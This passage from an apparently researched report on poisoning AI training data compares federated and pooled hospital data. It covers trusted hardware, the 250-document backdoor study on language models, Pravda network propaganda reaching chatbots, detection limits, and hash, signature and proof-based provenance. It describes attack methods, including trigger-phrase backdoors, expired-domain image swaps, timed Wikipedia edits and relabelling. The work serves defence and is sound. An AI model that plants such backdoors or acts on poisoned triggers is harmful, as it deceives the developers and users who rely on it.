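They rate their confidence as low and say that the attack has no precedent. Nobody has tested whether a few hundred ordinary-looking notes would change a clinical model, and the attackers would need hundreds of recruits to keep a secret for more than a year. The attack doesn't depend on federation, since it works on a single health system that keeps all its records centrally, but federation could make it harder to discover. If the recruits visited ten separate organisations, each organisation would see only a few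 dozen similar stories, while an analyst with access to all the notes could search for the repeated phrases.

### Pooling the data inside trusted hardware

One remedy for hidden data is to bring it together where software can check all of it. In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey of cryptography and AI, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) discuss four hospitals that want to train a diagnostic model on their patients' records. They object that federated learning does not ensure that contributions are genuine or that participants ran the training correctly, and that it tends to be slower and less accurate than central training. They propose that the hospitals send their records to a central machine with trusted hardware, which trains the model and releases only the model.

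The hospitals first agree on a training program. When the machine starts, its processor computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the software changes. *Kettle* (2026), which describes a system for proving how software was built, explains that this hash covers everything from the firmware upwards and that the hardware signs a report containing it. According to *Double Blind Evals* (2026), the machine also creates a new encryption key and includes the public half in the report, so that another machine cannot impersonate the approved one with a copied report. Each hospital sends its records only if the hash matches that of the version it approved. The finished model comes with a certificate that can state who contributed data and how the program trained it.

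The main benefit against poisoning is that no hospital can skip the checks. Abtahi and colleagues give the example of 50 hospitals with 20,000 records each, one of which adds 250 poisoned ones. They consider these undetectable by statistical checks because they make up only 0.025% of the total. But some checks look for a suspicious group within one diagnosis, and *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026), which tests such checks on medical images, explains that they depend on the poisoned share of that diagnosis. If a disease appears in 5% of genuine scans and the attacker labels all 250 poisoned scans with it, they join 1,000 genuine cases at the attacker's hospital and make up 20% of that diagnosis there. Across the pool, they join 50,000 genuine cases and make up only 0.5%.

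A check at the hospital therefore has a much better chance of finding the poison than a check on the whole pool. In a federation, however, an attacker who controls the hospital can fake the result. A central program that tracks where each record came from can run the same check on one hospital at a time, where the poisoned share is still 20%, and can also compare hospitals with each other. The attacker does not control these checks. This argument rests on a calculation, not an experiment, and a careful attacker could spread the poison over several diagnoses or hospitals.

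Pooling data does not make poison less harmful if the checks miss it. *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (2022) reports a theorem about linear and logistic regression, two simple kinds of model. Under certain assumptions, any damage a participant can do with false updates in federated learning can also be done, approximately, with poisoned data in central training. The theorem does not cover the neural networks that hospitals use to read X-rays, but it is a good reason not to count pooling itself as a defence.

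### What trusted hardware proves about the data

The signed report proves that a genuine processor started the approved software, but not that the software is any good. *Double Blind Evals* warns that a program nobody has reviewed could copy all the data out of the protected area. Similarly, a badly written program could omit the checks for poison, so the hospitals still need someone they trust to read the code.

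The report also does not prove that the data is true. Allen and colleagues give the example of a weather report, where a trusted system can prove which website the report came from but not that it is raining. Similarly, a mislabelled X-ray would enter the machine intact, with a valid certificate. For records that patients submit themselves, Allen and colleagues suggest software that proves a file came unaltered from the hospital's web portal. This would stop a patient from forging a record, but not a hospital from entering a false diagnosis. They expect that accepting only authenticated sources will make poisoning harder, and list how to measure the effect as an open research question.

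Trusted hardware also limits who can inspect the data. Even the operator is not supposed to see the records, so a radiologist cannot give a second opinion on a suspicious scan unless the program releases it. The hospitals can run the same automatic checks on all the records, but they lose some of the human inspection that makes pooling attractive.

Training inside trusted hardware is also still inefficient. NVIDIA has sold graphics processors with this protection since 2024. Allen and colleagues cite a slowdown of less than 7% for running a finished language model, but they list efficient training as an unsolved problem. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes full-scale training entirely inside trusted hardware as often impractical, because most available machines protect only the main processor. It proposes doing the heavy calculations on ordinary graphics processors and rechecking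 a random sample of them in the trusted hardware.

### The reply from supporters of federation

Supporters of federation answer that an intruder in a central store can reach all the data, whereas an intruder at one hospital reaches only that hospital's share. The case against federation considers the harm from hiding data but not the harm from a break-in at the centre. An earlier version of the medical paper, *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Healthcare AI Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2025), explicitly excludes attacks on the central server that combines the updates, and the published version assumes that attackers cannot reach the training infrastructure. The server in federated learning is a target too, but it does not hold the patients' records.

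Trusted hardware makes the central target harder to attack, because an administrator's password is no longer enough to read or change the data during training. The hospitals must instead trust the chip manufacturer and probably the operator too, though sources disagree about the operator. According to *Double Blind Evals*, a cloud provider could not read the data even by physically inspecting the memory. Allen and colleagues are less confident, and a documented attack called TEE.Fail supports their doubts. It tapped the connection to the memory and exploited the fact that current server processors encrypt identical data into identical ciphertext. Allen and colleagues conclude that cloud providers must guard the machines physically, and add that the design would not stop a manufacturer from helping a spy agency obtain valid reports for a fake machine.

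Software flaws are a further risk. One called ÆPIC Leak let attackers extract secrets and forge the signed reports without physical access. An attacker could use a forged report to persuade every hospital in the pool to send its records to a machine running a different program. An operator can also restart a protected program from an earlier saved state. Allen and colleagues discuss this as a danger to the memory of AI agents, but in a training run it might restore a batch of data that a hospital had already withdrawn.

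The other reply is that the owners of much sensitive data, such as patient records, data on financial crime and companies' network logs, would never pool it. Allen and colleagues accept that this is why federated learning exists, but they observe that medical organisations already pool records in commercial clouds, under contracts and standard security controls, so "never" is too strong. Where the owners do refuse, the relevant comparison is with a model trained on less data, not with a complete central pool.

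Abtahi and colleagues also see some advantages in federation. They warn that three to five compromised countries could poison a shared model in the European Health Data Space, which is meant to connect the health data of about 450 million people in 27 countries. But they add that differences between the countries could expose an attack, and that national authorities looking for anomalies together might notice one earlier than a central body would. Their proposed defence, MEDLEY, also relies on differences. It runs several models from different vendors, periods or institutions, and clinicians investigate when the models disagree in unusual patterns. The researchers have not yet tested it against poisoning.

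Hospitals can also combine federated governance with central training. Under the MLCommons blueprint, each hospital could keep control of its records and release them only to trusted hardware running a program that all the hospitals had approved. The objection that nobody can check the data therefore applies mainly to federated learning, and a consortium could answer much of it without giving up joint rules. The consortium would need to agree on who reviews the program, who may change it and what happens to a hospital whose records fail the checks.

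## The case that governance cannot stop poisoned data from legitimate sources

Supporters and critics of federation disagree about where to check data. On the third view, the location hardly matters, because a false diagnosis from a real hospital can carry a genuine signature and an accurate provenance record, and a central store would accept it as readily as a federation would. Records of origin don't stop this attack, though they stop some others, such as swapping the content behind a web address that a dataset already lists.

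Protection then has to come from screening the content, training methods that weaken any poison left in the data, and testing the finished model. Most of the evidence for this view comes from research on large language models, whose developers gather text from websites that never agreed to any common rules. The case depends heavily on how much poison an attacker needs. If it were several percent of the data, few legitimate sources could supply that much unnoticed.

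### The 250-document study

Before October 2025, researchers usually assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, to poison a model. A model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) trains on about 260 billion tokens, so 0.1% would be 260 million tokens. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, which reports the largest poisoning experiments up to that time.

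The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document consisted of the opening of an ordinary text, a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted the models to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. This behaviour does little harm, and they could measure it without further training.

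The researchers gave the models 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and measured the perplexity, or unpredictability, of the text the models wrote next. A rise of 50 with the trigger means visibly broken text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough.

The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's, yet the attack worked on both. If the share had mattered, the largest model should have been much harder to poison. When the researchers trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice the usual amount of data, the backdoor still appeared after roughly the same number of poisoned documents. Larger models may learn from fewer examples, which would offset their extra clean data.

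Smaller experiments gave the same result for other behaviours. The researchers resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They also fine-tuned a finished chatbot to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed. Even a small member of a federation could therefore supply enough poison. A rule limiting each source to 1% of ten million documents would still let each one contribute 100,000.

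The experiments did not test whether an outsider could get poisoned documents into the training data, because the researchers put them there themselves. The researchers also did not put the pretrained models through the safety training that developers apply before release, and they tried no defences. Continued training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, at different speeds in different runs. The largest model was small by current standards. In its account of the study, Anthropic adds that earlier researchers had found it harder to plant behaviours such as writing insecure code.

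Anthropic also argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker has to choose the poisoned documents first and the developer can then inspect the data and the model. It says attackers have mainly struggled to get any particular document into the training data, and that the number of documents mattered less because someone who could place one page could make it longer.

### Experiments since then

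Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment left on an ordinary website would reach a model. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers train on, and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. They then put poisoned comments into copies of the archived pages, without posting anything online, and ran the copies through the filters of an openly published training collection. About 72% of the comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those survived the filters. Overall, poisoned comments would get through on about 0.13% of all pages, roughly twice Wikipedia's share of that collection.

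By this estimate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 poisoned ones. That probably understates the work, because the comments averaged fewer than 40 words, while the documents in the 250-document study averaged 1,680 tokens.

Graf and colleagues also trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned, the largest model preferred the favoured company in 63.7% of test cases, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After instruction tuning, which turns a raw model into an assistant, the figures were 53.6% and 51.3%. At the highest dose of poison, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect after instruction tuning, and the largest kept less than 15%. Ordinary training can therefore remove much of the poison's effect, at least when the poison only shifts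 a preference and the model is fairly small.

Poisoning a model during fine-tuning takes fewer examples. *PoisonForge* (2026) reports that 10 poisoned examples in a fine-tuning set of about 1,000 steered a model's answers on one task in 16% to 67% of cases, depending on the model and the form of the poison. On another task, 20 examples worked better than 10 in seven of eight set-ups.

The damage from some attacks depends on the share of training data that is poisoned, not only on the number of poisoned documents. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured the loss of general quality that an availability attack aims to cause. In their training runs the damage grew with the poisoned share, and each doubling of the share multiplied it by a roughly constant factor. They also showed mathematically how such a curve can arise in a much simpler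 model. An attacker who wants to ruin a large model altogether therefore has to supply a lot of data, whereas a few hundred documents may be enough for a simple backdoor.

### The Pravda network

Propaganda can reach a model without any hidden trigger. The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) recounts that VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign interference online, exposed the network in February 2024, and that the network published more than 3.6 million articles that year. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, found the sites so awkward for human readers that it suspected they were meant mainly for machines, a tactic it called "LLM grooming". The articles would pass any check on origin, since each one sits at a known address and nobody has altered it.

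The articles can influence a chatbot if a developer includes them in the training data, or if the chatbot finds them in a web search and quotes them in an answer. A developer can block a website from search at any time, but cannot simply delete what a model has already learned.

Evidence about training is indirect. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), a study by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), found 37 Pravda articles in Common Crawl in November 2024 and about 40,000 in English a year later. The researchers could not test whether any model had absorbed them, because the model they used, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, had training data only up to December 2023, before most of the articles existed.

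They tested older propaganda instead. When given the opening of a January 2023 article on alleged biological laboratories in Ukraine by RT, the Russian state broadcaster, the model completed it almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times that year. But the model reproduced nothing from Reliable Russian News, a site run by another Russian campaign, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of its pages. A page in the archive may therefore never reach a model, or may leave no trace that this test can find. DFRLab expects the Pravda articles to skew future models and cites the 250-document study in support. That study trained models to respond to a rare phrase with gibberish, so it provides little evidence about whether 40,000 articles among billions of pages would change a model's account of the war in Ukraine.

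There is much more evidence about search results, but the figures vary widely. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported in March 2025 that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, object that NewsGuard did not publish all its questions and mixed up answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. They asked four chatbots 13 questions several times each. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site. Nearly all the citations were in answers to narrow questions that closely matched Pravda stories. The researchers blame "data voids", topics on which reliable sources have published little, more than deliberate manipulation. Their sample was small and entirely in English.

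In a larger study, *LLM grooming, measured*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) collected 18,263 answers from four AI assistants during Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. The assistants cited sources that hostile states own or influence in 34.6% of answers in Russian, 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. The rate did not rise before the vote, and the researchers attributed the differences mainly to how assistants retrieve sources.

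The highest figure comes from *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), a brief from the Global Disinformation Index (GDI). Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of the answers GDI counted. GDI deliberately picked topics with little or no mainstream coverage, so ordinary users would see such claims far less often. The American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* estimates that ordinary users in the EU receive 500,000 or more Russian-influenced answers about Ukraine a month, but the total is very rough because it comes from multiplying survey results and search trends.

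All these figures describe chatbots that can search the web, and choosing better sources would lower them. They are not evidence that anyone has poisoned a model's training. Blocking the network's own sites would not solve the whole problem. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports links to Pravda sites among Wikipedia's sources and in X's Community Notes, where users add context to posts. If a Wikipedia editor copies a claim from the network in good faith, the claim reaches the model through a source that most developers trust.

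### How often screening and testing fail

Knowing where data came from does not establish whether it is true, so someone has to examine the content, and the filters developers already use are poor at this. In the simulation by Graf and colleagues, 5.5% of pages with poisoned comments passed the filters, compared with 7.2% of pages with natural ones. The filters judge whether a page is well-formed English of reasonable quality, so they treat fluent false text much like fluent true text. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training. This removed gibberish, but about two-thirds of the false claims kept their meaning. The poison in the 250-document study is therefore probably among the easiest kinds to remove.

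Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can make a model misaligned even if it passes a screen specifically for harmful content. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that poisoned data with little effect on its own can create a hidden backdoor once a developer adds clean data of the same kind. A federation in which each member screens only its own dataset could miss this kind of poisoning, because nobody examines the combined data that the model learns from.

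Testing the finished model avoids this difficulty and also works for a company that buys a model without seeing the data. IARPA, the US intelligence research agency, ran a programme on such tests for several years. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main methods. Some tests look for statistical oddities in a model's parameters, which is quick but works best on small models. Others search for an input that triggers a hidden behaviour, which takes far more computing but was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions. The researchers consider the established methods unworkable for today's large language models because there are too many possible inputs to search.

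Researchers have found that models pick up weaknesses resembling backdoors from ordinary data. If every cow in the training pictures stands on grass, for instance, a model may rely on the grass to recognise cows. Finding a trigger therefore does not prove that anyone planted it. Nobody can yet remove a backdoor and be certain that none of it remains.

*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) tests a detector on fine-tuned models, some of which an attacker had poisoned to steer their answers on a single task. Even when given the task to examine, the detector caught only 61 to 64 of 108 poisoned models, depending on the run. It caught about a third of those trained on 10 poisoned examples and about 60% of those trained on 50. It also wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models. That sample is too small to establish the false alarm rate, but if the rate is right and one model in 1,000 is poisoned, a company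 that tested every model would get more than 50 false alarms for each poisoned model it caught.

Tests that use only ordinary requests are even weaker. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) describes models that turn plain requests into computer commands and have hidden behaviour planted during pretraining. After later training, the models almost never produced the attacker's output unless the trigger was present, and they were as capable as models trained on clean data.

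### Who sets the standard

IARPA's programme aimed to test models without relying on information about their training data. Reese and colleagues still advise organisations to combine such tests with careful data sourcing, checks on where a model came from, filtering while the model runs and continuous monitoring. Their advice suggests that governance still matters.

Screening also needs governance, because a detection algorithm cannot decide which errors to accept. A developer could keep out poisoned comments by deleting every comment section, but would lose a great deal of genuine discussion. In a hospital consortium, a strict check for unusual scans would reject the most data from the hospital that treats the rarest diseases, so that hospital will want a say in setting the threshold. The members also have to agree on which datasets to screen, who runs the check, and how a hospital can appeal.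 Appeals matter because a false alarm looks like an accusation, and in federated learning only the hospital that supplied a scan can open it.

The proposed remedies for propaganda again rely on rules about origin. Nobody can check millions of articles a year for truth, so developers judge the publisher instead. The developers of TildeOpen singled out web domains under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, when handling their training data. GDI suggests that a regularly updated exclusion list of sites linked to malicious state actors might help. Graf and colleagues propose flagging pages where anyone can comment without logging in. A page's origin helps a developer decide how much scrutiny the page needs, even though it doesn't show whether the page is false, and the third view underrates this use of provenance.

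The quality of such lists depends on the people who keep them. Governments decide on sanctions through a legal procedure, whereas a private list depends on its publisher's judgement, and a site listed by mistake needs a way to be removed. Graf and colleagues warn that attackers could more easily saturate languages with little text online, and the filters they tested were built for English. A central team that works in English would struggle to tell a reliable Russian-language news site in Latvia from a copy of Pravda. A federation could leave that judgement to members who read the language, though an attacker who controlled one of those members would then help write the list.

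## Which attacks do hashes, signatures and provenance records stop?

Hashes and digital signatures reveal tampering, but not whether the data was sound before anyone signed it. How much they help a federation therefore depends on how attackers usually get in, and there are no good figures on that. Most systems researchers have proposed since 2021 come with speed measurements or feature comparisons, not tests against an attacker.

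### How to make a dataset tamper-evident

A single hash of a whole dataset would reveal that something had changed but not where, and checking one record would mean reading all the others. A Merkle tree, which Ralph Merkle described in 1979, avoids both problems by combining the hashes of individual records step by step. Suppose a consortium holds 1,000,000 chest X-rays:

1. Software computes a hash of each record, including its label.
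2. It hashes these hashes in pairs, which leaves 500,000, then pairs those up, and so on. After 20 rounds a single hash remains, the root of the tree.
3. The person responsible for the dataset signs the root with a private key. Anyone who has the matching public key can check who signed it.
4. The consortium enters the signed root in an append-only log, which accepts new entries but does not let anyone edit or delete old ones.
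5. Before each training run, software recomputes the root from the stored records and stops the run if it differs from the signed one.

If an intruder changes one label from "pneumonia" to "clear", the hash of that record changes, and so does one hash in each of the 20 rounds up to the root. The signature no longer matches, so training stops. The consortium can find the altered record by comparing the new tree with a stored copy and following the differing hashes down. It still needs a clean copy to restore the label. *AI Integrity* (2026), a study of defences against backdoors, recommends keeping several copies in different places and checking their hashes regularly.

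An auditor who has only the signed root can check a single X-ray with about 20 hashes. The auditor hashes the X-ray, combines the result with the neighbouring hash at each of the 20 levels, and checks whether the final result equals the root. The 20 hashes take up 640 bytes, and the auditor never sees the other 999,999 X-rays.

Hash trees suit a federation because hospitals can share hashes without sharing scans. If 20 hospitals hold 50,000 scans each, every hospital can build its own tree in 16 rounds of hashing and sign the root. A joint tree over the 20 roots adds five rounds, so checking one scan against the joint root takes 21 hashes, compared with 20 for a single tree over all one million scans. The coordinator also gets a fixed record of the dataset each hospital committed to.

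A hash can reveal changes only to the data it covers. *Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2025) proposes a Merkle tree for a system that recognises vehicles by sound. Each record's hash covers its identifier, its label, the audio file and the features computed from the audio. If it covered only the audio, an intruder could change every label without changing the tree's root hash.

### From VAMP to faster checks

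*Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes, England and Kane, 2021) adapts a Microsoft system, built to authenticate photos, video and audio, for use in machine learning. The adapted system, VAMP, gives each dataset, program and model a manifest, a signed file that contains its hashes. An item's manifest can point to the manifests of the items used to make it. A hospital that fine-tunes a bought model could trace it to the original training data if every earlier party had also issued a manifest.

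VAMP also records manifests in a shared ledger, which preserves the order of entries. Signatures alone are not enough because they depend on the signer's clock, which the signer may deliberately set wrong. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) proposes recording dataset hashes in a ledger before training begins, so that nobody can later change the record of a model's training data.

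Stokes and colleagues assume that VAMP's own computers, manifest database, ledger and certificate authorities are secure. They consider this reasonable because they designed the system with security as the main concern. The assumption excludes attackers who break into the checking system itself, and a federation would still have to decide which member should run that system.

Later work tried to make the checks fast enough to run every time. Gan and Ghodsi (2025) argue in *Sentry* that this is necessary because insiders can alter stored files, and cite an intern who sabotaged models at ByteDance, TikTok's owner. On an ordinary processor, checking took 41% of the time needed to load and prepare a set of images, and 76% for a set of texts. *Sentry* cut the share to between 5% and 15% by moving the work to the graphics processor. The tests used about 50,000 small images and 40,000 short texts,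 so they do not show how the method performs on billions of records.

*Sentry* checks a dataset by adding up the hashes of its records instead of using a tree. Since the order of addition does not matter, it can check data that the training software has shuffled. It keeps a separate total for each source, and raising the number of sources from 1 to 128 lengthened the check by only 15%. A consortium could therefore verify each hospital's signature separately in little extra time. The total is complete only after the last batch, so the software detects an altered record after the model has already trained on it, and the team must discard the run. Checking everything beforehand, as VAMP usually does, avoids this but requires reading the data an extra time.

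In *TAIBOM*, Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues (2025) extend the software bill of materials, a list of a program's components, to AI. Their system signs each version of the data, code and model and links them. They list detecting poisoned data as one of its uses, but it detects only differences from the signed version. They acknowledge this limit when they warn that "trusted" does not mean "secure".

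For datasets of many petabytes, Safronov and colleagues suggest signing only a sample of the data blocks, which would weaken the protection a lot. If the sample covered 1% of the blocks, a single altered block would go undetected 99% of the time. An intruder who altered 250 documents in different blocks, the number that planted a backdoor in the 250-document study, would go undetected about 8% of the time. An intruder who could see which blocks were signed could alter only unsigned ones and would go undetected every time.

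Most published data is unsigned, so a defence needs a rule for missing signatures. In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose a gate that inspects every dataset, model or software package before it enters a trusted environment. The gate admits an item if the evidence supports the claims made for it, blocks it if it breaks a rule, and quarantines it for human review if evidence is missing. Tan and colleagues state that integrity checks alone cannot rule out backdoors.

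Dahme is the only one of these researchers who also carried out a poisoning attack. The dataset had about 9,600 recordings from road junctions in Melbourne, and fewer than 3% were of trucks. After Dahme relabelled 48 truck recordings as cars, the model classified 95.7% of trucks as cars, averaged over three training runs. Overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%, because trucks are so rare that getting all of them wrong can lower it by less than 3 percentage points. When Dahme's pipeline received an altered list of labels, it found that the root did not match and aborted.

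That result covers only changes made after the software computed the root. Dahme's list of possible attackers includes a labelling company controlled by an attacker. If the company relabelled the 48 trucks before delivering the data, the pipeline would sign the false labels and raise no alarm. Dahme also goes too far in concluding that cryptographic records are the only reliable defence, since the paper's own comparison of controls lists per-class accuracy as enough to expose the relabelled trucks.

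| System | Reported cost | What the researchers tested |
|---|---|---|
| VAMP (Stokes and colleagues) | None for training data | That the software works; no attacks |
| *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi) | 5–15% of data preparation time, 5–6.5% more storage | Speed |
| TAIBOM (Safronov and colleagues) | None | Its features against those of other documentation tools |
| Admission gate (Tan and colleagues) | None yet | Nothing yet; they outline an evaluation |
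| Merkle pipeline (Dahme) | None | One altered list of labels, which it rejected |

### When the party that trains is dishonest

In federated learning, each hospital checks its own data against the signed root, so a dishonest hospital could sign the root of a clean dataset and then train on different data. To rule this out, the group needs evidence about the training itself.

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a statement about data without revealing the data. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025), the trainer commits to a dataset through a Merkle tree. For every training step, the trainer proves that the examples came from that tree and that the update followed the declared method. The proofs can also show that training stayed within agreed limits, for example on how many medical texts it used.

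Proving one training step took 17 to 31 seconds, and checking the final proof took less than 0.2 seconds. One pass through the 200,000 examples, in batches of 64, takes about 3,100 steps, so proving them one after another would take roughly 15 to 27 hours. Several machines can share the work. The method covers only fine-tuning that freezes the original model and trains a small set of added parameters.

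Akgül and colleagues suggest that a federation's coordinator check a random share of each participant's training steps. If it checked 10%, a hospital that cheated in a single step would have a 90% chance of going undetected, but one that cheated in 50 steps would almost certainly be caught. The checks are meant to catch a trainer who uses unapproved examples, skips steps or changes settings, not a hospital that puts false labels into its approved dataset.

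Extending such proofs to the full training of a large model is much harder. Allen and colleagues explain that training, unlike running a finished model, takes a long time, involves randomness and builds each step on the one before. According to *Training Witnesses* (2026), earlier cryptographic proofs covered only tiny or very simple networks. The paper's method instead checks random samples of the computation, and can also provide evidence that a given piece of data was not used.

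*zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proofs for much larger models, taking 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. This is possible because the proofs leave out the calculations that update the model. The trainer commits to the finished model, an auditor then picks some text, and the proof shows how the model scores on it. The trainer therefore cannot prepare for the test, but the proof does not reveal what the model trained on. *ZKPROV* (2025) lets a provider prove that a designated authority authenticated the training dataset, without revealing the records. The value of that proof depends on how well the authority inspected the data.

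Weaker forms of evidence are easier to fake. In "proof of learning", the trainer saves the model at intervals and a checker repeats part of the training to see whether the results match. *SciCheck* (2026) cites research in which attackers produced logs that passed this check using less computation than honest training. Full cryptographic proofs can also fail if the trainer chooses the audit data. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes how forged audit data let a badly behaved model pass. Several of the nine published papers it examines describe methods vulnerable to this attack. The remedy is to audit on fresh data independent of the model and its training set. In a consortium, another hospital or an outside body would have to supply that data.

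### Web content that changes after publication

The best evidence that hashes can stop a practical attack comes from image datasets on the web. Publishers often cannot distribute the pictures because of copyright, privacy or storage costs, so they publish a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures. Some of the domains on the list expire, and anyone who buys one can serve different pictures to everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards.

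*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined ten such datasets and found that an attacker could control at least 0.01% of the images in each for less than $60 a year. LAION-400M lists 408 million images, so 0.01% is about 41,000. With $1,000, an attacker could have controlled about 200,000 of its images.

Carlini and colleagues trained a model on LAION-400M after replacing 1,000 pictures in their own copy. The simulated attacker could not change the captions, but the model still misclassified a chosen picture in 60% of attempts. In a separate test, the attack made a safety filter flag a chosen picture as unsafe more than 90% of the time.

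The researchers also bought six expired domains per dataset to see whether anyone still used the lists. Their server returned only error messages, but over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They then searched two of the datasets for signs that someone had already carried out the attack and found none.

If the publisher attaches a hash to each address, the user's software can discard every picture that no longer matches. This blocks the attack completely, as long as the picture was harmless when the publisher computed the hash. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the publishers, six of the datasets gained hashes.

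Hash checks also reject harmless changes that website owners make to their pictures. Carlini and colleagues compared their 2018 copy of a dataset of 3.3 million images with a fresh download in 2023. Of these images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. Website owners had resized, cropped or re-encoded many of the rest. A strict check would have left a third of the original dataset. More tolerant hashes ignore small changes, but attackers can design pictures to fool them.

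Hashes are also useless if nobody checks them. Two older datasets already had them, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them. Carlini and colleagues added a check to img2dataset, the most widely used download tool, but users have to switch it on. Three large datasets that appeared after the first version of their paper still came without hashes. Members of a federation can agree that their software will refuse any file without a matching hash, while the publisher of a public list cannot force anyone to check.

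### Edits timed to catch a snapshot

Wikipedia's volunteers undo most vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic copies of the site, and an edit that gets into a copy stays there. Wikipedia copies the articles in its English edition twice a month, in a fixed order and at a steady pace. Carlini and colleagues could predict to within about 30 minutes when it would copy a given article, so an attacker could edit the article shortly before, with a fair chance that no volunteer would undo the edit in time.

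"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" estimates that an attacker could get malicious text into 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles by editing them just before a snapshot is taken. The estimate is based on records of past edits, not a live test. Estimates for other languages range from about 1% to 25%, and most of them were more vulnerable than English. These figures assume that Wikipedia does not block the attacker or limit the number of edits, which it probably would, so they are more useful as a sign that the timing works than as a forecast. An attacker who wanted to poison only a few hundred articles would need to reach far less than 6.5%.

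Hashing a finished copy of Wikipedia does not stop this attack, because the hash will match a copy that already contains the malicious edit. Carlini and colleagues calculate that copying articles in random order over 24 hours would protect 89.5% of them, because volunteers took about 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism. The publisher could also hold each copy back for a day and apply corrections from trusted editors before release. Volunteers undo about half of malicious edits within five minutes and about 90% within a day, so this delay would cut the vandalism in the copy by a factor of five. It would work less well in languages with few editors or against edits too subtle for a reader to notice.

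A hospital consortium could adopt the same rule. If each hospital waited a week before signing a new batch, any corrections its radiologists made in that time would be included in the version everyone trains on.

### Poison that arrives before the signature, and stolen keys

Hashes, signatures and provenance records do not stop a hospital from submitting false diagnoses under its own name, because later checks confirm only that nobody has changed the diagnoses. The three attacks NIST documents, on Tay, Gmail's spam filter and VirusTotal, did not involve tampering either. Signed records might at most have helped identify who sent the bad input. Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they do not support the idea that tampering is the main danger.

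Raw web crawls are an extreme form of this problem. The publisher of a list of image addresses saw the original pictures and can record their hashes. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, has no earlier trusted version of a page to compare with, and Carlini and colleagues note that web pages change too freely for a large change to count as a warning sign. A developer can hash its copy of the archive after downloading it, which protects the copy against later tampering but not against poison it already contains.

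An intruder who steals a hospital's private key can alter old records, rebuild the tree and sign the new root, and the next check will succeed. The append-only log still holds the old root, so the replacement is visible. But hospitals correct and add records all the time, so a new root is not suspicious in itself. Requiring a second hospital to sign any change to old records would stop an intruder who had only one key.

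Once the group discovers that a key was stolen, it has to decide which signatures to distrust. If it can work out when the theft happened, it can use the order of entries in the log to separate those made before the theft from those made after. Safronov and colleagues leave withdrawing bad signatures to future work. A federation of 20 hospitals has 20 keys that someone could steal, and some hospitals will guard theirs badly, but a stolen key exposes only one hospital's records.

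Signing keys may also become insecure over time. Dahme warns that attackers could collect signed records today and forge false histories once quantum computers can break current signatures, and recommends newer signatures designed to resist quantum attacks. This matters for medical data because hospitals may reuse a dataset for a decade or longer.

### What the security agencies recommend

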